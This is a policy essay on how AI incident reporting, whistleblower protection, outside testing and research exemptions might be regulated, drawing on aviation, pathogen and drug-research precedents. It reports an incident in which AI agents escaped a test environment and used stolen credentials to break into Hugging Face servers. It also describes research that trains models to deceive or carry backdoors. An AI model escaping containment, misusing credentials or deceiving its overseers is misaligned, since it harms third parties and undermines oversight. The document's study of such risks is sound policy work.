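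Even invited evaluators can publish only part of what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had a high level of access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A government could receive such evidence in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the government's interpretation, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

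### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

State officials quoted in Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside the four kinds of critical safety incident the law recognises. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model both count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or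 seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his stricter bill, SB 1047, and sign the narrower law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

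According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI as the company disclosed more activity by rogue agents. The state sued on 16 November. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

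The lawsuit concerns security, not disclosure, and companies would have less reason to prevent accidents if admitting to them always gave protection from lawsuits. But another lab deciding whether to disclose a similar accident will notice that OpenAI was sued, which makes reporting less attractive in the earlier concealment calculation. OpenAI probably had little to gain from silence, because another company was the victim and might have traced the attack. The lawsuit is more likely to discourage reports of accidents that stay inside a lab, where the chance of detection is low.

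Public records do little to fill this gap. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database had collected more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but that these covered tangible harm from AI systems already in use. The database did not track near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent as models improve.

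### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

When a company keeps an incident quiet, its staff may be the only people who can reveal it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some employees who disclose serious dangers or violations of the law. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work may not qualify. To be protected, an employee must also make the disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

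OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but OpenAI did not publish the details.

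The three disputed this in a four-page letter and in posts of their own:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
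- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company has to protect confidential information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while working on safety. The three accounts differ, so the reason for one dismissal may not explain the others.

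The effect on colleagues depends more on what they believe the reason was than on the true reason. The three wrote in their letter that current employees were afraid to speak up, but the company had already dismissed them and they were arguing a case. Nobody has measured whether staff now report fewer concerns. The select agent prosecutions could also have frightened people who had done nothing wrong, because scientists could not easily tell which mistakes would lead to an FBI investigation. Colleagues face the same uncertainty when a company won't say what dismissed staff did.

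### Training a model to misbehave

AI safety researchers sometimes have to create the problem they want to study, much as vaccine researchers have to infect animals. They train small models to deceive people or follow hidden instructions, then test whether they can detect or reverse the behaviour.

For example, a team might want to know whether training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The team could have an AI model write training data for a small research model and revise it until it passed the screen. If the small model misbehaved after training on that data, developers would learn that they could not rely on the screen alone.

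Another team might mix clean data into harmful data to test whether this weakens the harm or creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The answer would matter to anyone who buys or combines training data. Both experiments could also help an attacker, as a paper on how bacteria resist a drug could.

A compute threshold would not cover experiments on models of this size. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

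6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Suppose a university group starts with a published model of 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original run took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 140 times below California's threshold. Training it further on 10 million tokens of harmful data would add less than a millionth of that.

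A release rule would usually not cover the work either, unless the group published the altered model and the rule applied to small models. Vetting and training licences would matter more when researchers needed to repeat an experiment on an advanced model. They will often need to, because a small model, like a weakened strain of anthrax, can be an imperfect substitute. The SAFE AI bill's limits on automated AI research might also cover an experiment in which an AI model writes and revises the training data.

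The main danger to this research would be a rule based on what an experiment could produce. The 2026 dual-use policy for biology works this way. An AI version might require approval before anyone trained a model to deceive its overseers or evade a safety screen, whatever the model's size. Both experiments described above would probably need approval. But a company that produced a deceptive model by accident would not have applied for approval, because it had no reason to expect the result. The rule would therefore mainly affect people trying to understand the problem.

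A legislature can avoid much of this with a short exemption. SB 53 excludes deception that takes place in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a lab doesn't have to report deception that a test was meant to provoke. A regulator might reasonably want a narrower exemption for a large and capable model, which could do serious damage if it escaped from the test.

### Access for outside testers

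Outside evaluators usually see unreleased models only when the developer invites them. The three former OpenAI employees feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the company could end it, and evaluators who hope to be invited back may be reluctant to embarrass the developer.

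Academics mostly study models whose weights are public, or test commercial models through the same services customers use. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, which safety testers have to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that the fear of losing an account or facing a lawsuit discourages this work. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find.

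Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice similarly agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators over their tests or published findings, provided the evaluators don't, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or misuse private user data. American law offers researchers less protection. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to create a copyright exemption for research into AI's trustworthiness, partly because account bans and companies' terms, rather than copyright law, seemed to be the main obstacles to it.

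Legal protection doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model, and companies worry that an attacker could pose as a researcher. A registry of testers could help companies tell attackers from researchers, but it would also exclude students and hobbyists who find flaws by chance. Background checks would add another delay. If they took as long as those at high-containment laboratories, a visiting evaluator might spend longer waiting for clearance than testing the model.

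### What safety research could gain

Mandates can also fund research, because a law that requires audits creates a market for people who can test models, and some of their methods will be useful to everyone. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by 1 January 2029. The state also announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). But most of the new money would probably go to tests that the law requires, with less for open-ended studies of how models become misaligned.

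Shared reports could be more useful than the audits. Kolt, who did the work at Google DeepMind, and colleagues proposed that developers send governments details of their training runs, risks and safety measures. Independent experts would also receive the information about risks and safety measures, as would other developers that contributed their own. If ten companies each reported two near misses a year, each would learn about 18 it might otherwise never have heard of.

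The difficulty is deciding what to share. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for aligning a model with its developer's wishes can also make the model more useful, so a company may regard its best safety work as a trade secret. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest that disputes over what to share would be common.

### Predictions for incident reports

The predictions below use the same assumptions and confidence levels as those on relocation. They also assume that each law defines incidents broadly enough to include the Hugging Face break-in. A register of only names and addresses would have almost no effect on reporting.

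| Mandate | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Reports increase from the first year to the second | High | The number stays level or falls |
| Vetting | Staff who need clearance become less willing to report mistakes | Low | Anonymous surveys find them as willing as staff who don't need it |
| Training licence | Labs report fewer borderline incidents while an application is pending | Moderate | They report as often during applications as at other times |

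Reports of select agent accidents rose 17-fold in six years, probably because laboratories learned what to report. AI developers would also be learning what to report, while running more AI agents that can cause incidents, so an increase in reports would be weak evidence that the models were becoming more dangerous. The prediction that licensing would discourage reporting is based on the fear of punishment that some laboratories described to federal inspectors. An AI lab with a $140 million training run awaiting approval has much more to lose from an embarrassing report than those laboratories did.

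### Predictions for classifying projects

| Mandate | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A 10²⁶ threshold misses at least one of the ten most capable models on sale | High | Audited filings show that all ten exceeded it |
| Vetting | Labs restrict access to model weights so that fewer staff need checks | Moderate | The share of technical staff with access falls by less than a tenth |
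| Training licence | Labs train more in stages that each fall below the threshold, if the law counts stages separately | Moderate | Exempt stages account for no more of their computation than before |

If a rule is based on computation, AI labs should make fewer honest mistakes than biologists did about whether it applies to them, because computation is easier to measure than the result of an experiment is to predict. A rule based on a model's dangerous abilities would not have this advantage. Restricting access to model weights could leave fewer people able to steal them, but it might also keep out some of the lab's own safety researchers.

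### Predictions for safety research

| Mandate | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Experiments on small misaligned models continue as before | High | Papers on them fall by more than 10% relative to other research on small models |
| Registration with shared reports | Most large labs contribute near misses in order to see those of others | Low | Fewer than half contribute any |
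| Vetting | Fewer outsiders test models before release | Moderate | The number with access stays level or rises |
| Training licence | Large labs at least double their spending on outside audits | Moderate | Spending less than doubles |
| Approval for experiments that could make a model dangerous | Academics drop or redesign some misalignment studies | Moderate | Their output keeps pace with similar research that needs no approval |

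Confidence in the prediction about shared reports is low because a large lab may learn little from smaller rivals, and because California's lawsuit gives every developer reason to ask who else will read its reports. If labs refuse to share near misses even when promised confidentiality, they are more likely to be protecting trade secrets than to fear the regulator.

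## Which rules keep research in place and reports coming in?

Exempting low-risk studies from review is the only reform below whose effect anyone has measured. After the United States widened its exemptions from ethics review, the share of exempt studies at veterans' hospitals more than tripled, although staff failed to obtain consent slightly more often. Nobody has shown that tiered pathogen rules or faster registration for drug researchers kept scientists in the field. The American protected reporting system for aviation receives about 10,000 reports a month, but there is no similar unprotected system to compare it with.

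### A top tier for pathogens

Before the 2012 amendments, the select agent rules were the same for every laboratory, whichever agent it held. Morse notes that this made legitimate research on the less dangerous agents difficult, and that in 2009 a federal advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it into tiers by risk. Supporters of tiering argued that people with some microbiological training can isolate many select agents from nature, so securing a laboratory's stock may do little to stop them.

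The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) called for security that matched the risk and did as little harm as possible to legitimate use. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) explains that the order told officials to designate a top tier of agents and toxins, explore graded protection for it and consider shortening the select agent list. Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported that a federal panel scored all 82 agents and toxins against 20 criteria. The government put 13 of them in the top tier, called Tier 1. The list Morse published in 2015 had 65 entries.

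Laboratories with Tier 1 agents had to add intrusion alarms, a health programme for staff, yearly briefings on insider threats and screening of visitors and their vehicles. Other registered laboratories avoided these duties but still needed certificates, background checks and inventories. Tiering therefore added burdens for Tier 1 laboratories without removing many from the others. Most of the relief went to laboratories whose only agent came off the list, since they no longer had to register. But the same amendments added the SARS virus to the list, and some scientists closed their SARS programmes.

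The other laboratories may still have benefited from tiering, because officials might otherwise have imposed the new security on everyone after the FBI traced the anthrax letters to an Army scientist. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. A researcher could do so by comparing papers and funding before and after 2012 for agents in Tier 1, agents left below it and agents removed from the list. The drawback of tiering is that if officials rank a dangerous agent too low, it will be easier to steal.

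### Fewer ethics reviews

The revised Common Rule took effect in January 2019. It increased the categories of exempt research from six to eight and ended yearly review for most low-risk studies. Some exempt studies still need a "limited" review of how they protect privacy. Walch-Patterson (2020) explains this procedure in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*.

*Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) used audits from more than 100 research sites run by the Department of Veterans Affairs.

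| | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active studies that were exempt | 6.1% | 6.2% | 21.9% |
| Audited studies needing continuing review | 83.2% | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Consent forms missing or unsigned | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| Required privacy authorisations missing | 0.56% | 0.66% | 0.85% |

The revision probably caused most of the fall in reviews. The exempt share was flat for three years, then rose every year as more studies came under the new rules. But Tsan did not measure how many hours researchers saved. The number of active studies fell by 8% between 2016 and 2024, so there is no sign that lighter review led to more research.

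The rate of missing consent quadrupled between 2016 and 2024, but nearly all of that rise came before the revision, since the rate had already reached 0.11% in 2018. Tsan also concludes from the rise that the revision weakened protection, but its timing gives little support for that. Over three-year periods, which give a steadier comparison, missing consent rose from 0.06% in 2016–18 to 0.10% in 2022–24, and missing privacy authorisations rose from 0.63% to 0.85%. Serious, unexpected harm from research showed no clear trend.

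The rate of missing consent peaked at 0.39% in 2021, during the pandemic, which complicates the comparison. Tsan blames the revision mainly because the errors continued after the disruption had eased. But the audits had no comparison group, and the revision still required consent in these studies. Tsan suggests that confusion about the new requirements distracted staff, which is plausible, but the audits can't confirm it.

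Requiring a single board to review studies at several sites seems to have worked less well. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites research which found that the requirement had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it". Participants in a 2022 workshop that Tsan describes blamed duplicate reviews and differences between institutions' policies. Unlike an exemption, which removes a review, a single board still has to coordinate with every hospital.

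### Faster registration for drug research

Schedule I, the strictest category of American drug control, covers drugs such as heroin and LSD that the government considers open to abuse and without an accepted medical use. Scientists must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to study them. In its 2021 testimony, *The Overdose Crisis*, the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) reported that scientists had received inconsistent guidance on who and what a registration covered. Some said the inconsistency had deterred or prevented research. In another submission to Congress, quoted by Marijuana Moment, NIDA complained that DEA field agents and research institutions interpreted the requirements differently.

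Congress addressed many of these complaints in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), which also placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class.

| Complaint | Change in the 2025 Act |
|---|---|
| Unclear whether colleagues need their own registrations | They can work under a registered researcher, who answers for their actions, unless the government objects within 30 days |
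| Unclear whether each site needs a registration | One covers an institution's sites in the same city or county |
| Unclear whether preparing doses counts as manufacturing | Researchers can make small quantities for a study, but cannot grow marijuana |
| A larger quantity means registering again | For fast-track studies, a supplementary notice is enough |
| Research stops when a drug joins Schedule I | Scientists already registered for Schedule I can continue if they apply within 90 days |

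The Act also creates a fast track for studies that the FDA has authorised or that one of three federal departments conducts or funds. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can send a notice and start 30 days later, so the licence now works much like a registration for these scientists. Scientists without that registration must wait for a decision, which the government has 45 days to make. The 45 days start only when the notice is complete, and the Act doesn't let the applicant start work if the government misses the deadline.

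The government was slow to put the changes into practice. Representative Steve Cohen complained in a letter to the attorney general and the DEA that they had missed the 16 January 2026 deadline for issuing rules. *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines*, by the campaign group Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), describes a researcher who tried to use the fast track by sending the new notice but also filed a standard application, presumably for fear that the notice would not be enough. SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act Scientists Are Still Waiting* reports that guidance had still not appeared a year after the Act passed.

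It is too early to know whether the Act has increased research. Privately funded laboratory studies without FDA authorisation don't qualify for its fast track, so they make a good comparison group. If the fast track works, the wait before a first experiment should fall more for federally funded studies than for this group.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

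The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 but recognised that people would be reluctant to trust an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976.

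A pilot, mechanic or anyone else can send NASA a report with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Two analysts screen the report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt, keeps no copy of it and removes other identifying details from the report. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it.

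As FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains, the agency will not ask NASA who filed a report or use one to punish anybody, except where it describes a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. The FAA can also learn of a mistake from another source and find that the pilot broke a rule. If the pilot can produce the receipt, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, as long as:

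- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA had found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it

Monthly reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have increased from about 400 at the start to 8,841 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now generally exceed 10,000. In the select agent programme, by contrast, the officials who receive accident reports also inspect laboratories and refer every reported loss to the FBI.

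The volume of aviation reports doesn't prove that immunity works. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so the total depends partly on how much people fly. Estimates in NASA's *Supporting Statement* also imply that about 85% of aviation reports come through airlines' own systems, so some of the growth may reflect better data links rather than greater trust. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone.

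NASA maintains that removing the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data, but gives no estimate of its size. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, though it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". One possible test is to compare any reports that the FAA received in the programme's first year with those that NASA received in the next. Processing is cheap, at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. The drawback is that some people who broke a safety rule escape punishment.

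### Thresholds and exemptions for AI

The select agent reform suggests that a tiered AI rule will help small groups only if the lower tier imposes light duties. A large jump in duties at one threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a $500,000 yearly audit applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a start-up is planning a run 5% above that level. It can avoid the audit by training slightly less, with little loss in the model's performance. If crossing 10²⁵ required only a short filing, and audits began at 10²⁶, the start-up would have little reason to shrink its run.

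Tiers can also reflect the type of model. Kolt and colleagues note that President Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A lower threshold covers smaller models in areas where officials see a specific danger, but officials may choose the wrong types. McKernon and colleagues would limit the burden by requiring full entries only for the most capable models in a family. Developers would confirm or update these entries twice a year. Officials would then know less about the other models, one of which could be dangerous in a way the developer hadn't tested.

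A research exemption could protect safety experiments from rules about dangerous models. But if it covered anything a company called research, the company could use a powerful model internally for months without telling anyone. A narrower exemption could cover experiments on small or already public models, and tests of larger ones in a sealed environment. Someone other than the researcher could quickly check that the environment was secure, much as a limited ethics review checks privacy. Random audits would catch some false or mistaken claims to the exemption, but would add paperwork.

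### Deadlines and public money

Registration like New York's needs no decision deadline, because the company can proceed once it has filed. Under a training licence, cutting the 90-day review in the earlier example to 30 days would save up to $92 million if the lab had no other use for its idle chips.

The law must specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. If the lab can go ahead, an understaffed office may fail to stop a dangerous training run. If the lab has to keep waiting, the deadline may achieve little. The drug law's compromise would suit AI fairly well. Developers that had already passed a security check could start after a short notice period unless the regulator objected, while new applicants waited for a decision. This would favour established companies, so the regulator would also need a firm deadline for deciding on newcomers' applications. Legislators should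 also put the notice form in the law, so that the fast track doesn't depend on an agency issuing rules on time.

Public money could help groups that can't afford to comply. If the government pays a share g of the fixed cost, the earlier condition for a lab to comply becomes

B ≥ (1 − g) × F ÷ (1 − s)

where B is still the lab's budget, F the fixed cost and s the relative value of unregulated work. In the earlier example, paying 80% of the cost would cut the minimum budget from about $1.7 million to about $333,000, so the academic group with $1 million a year would continue its regulated work. Paying for 50 such groups would cost $20 million a year. Groups would then have less reason to keep their compliance costs down, so a fixed grant or a shared compliance office would probably be better than refunding whatever they spent. Large developers don't need the help.

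McKernon and colleagues also propose requiring companies that use advanced models to check that the models are registered. A developer that did not register a model would then lose customers as well as risk a fine, set as a percentage of turnover. This combination could be a stronger incentive to register than New York's penalty of $1,000 a day, but customers would have to do some of the enforcement work. Their checks would not catch unregistered models that a developer never sells.

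### A separate body for AI incidents

Under an AI version of the aviation system, incident reports would go to a body that could not fine anyone. New York's office will both take developers' filings and have the power to fine them, two roles that aviation separates. In California, the emergency services office receives incident reports and the attorney general brings cases. This separation would provide similar protection only if the law stopped the office from passing on reports for use in enforcement.

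The aviation limits on immunity would exclude some of the most serious AI incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not qualify, because it harmed another company and involved stolen credentials. An agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment would be more likely to qualify. Outsiders are least likely to discover near misses like this, so the regulator would lose few cases it could otherwise have brought by granting immunity for them.

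Two features of the aviation system would need to change for AI. Removing names hides one pilot among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a technical description could identify the company. The receiving body would have to summarise several incidents together or share details only with a small group. The five-year limit would also be too strict for a company running huge numbers of AI agents, because a single violation would end its protection for years and remove much of its reason to report. A better rule might withdraw immunity when a company repeats a failure it reported but did not fix.

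Employees need protection from their employers as well as from the regulator. NASA runs a similar reporting system for railways through agreements with the rail companies, and its statement on the two systems lists employment action among the things reporters are protected from. An AI law could let staff report directly to the receiving body with the same protection. Some reports would be trivial or reveal trade secrets, so the body would need technical staff and strong security.

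Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be the best recipients of reports in their own fields. These agencies would understand the reports better, but they could miss a pattern across several fields unless they shared what they received. Any agency that could also punish developers would need the same ban on using the reports for enforcement.
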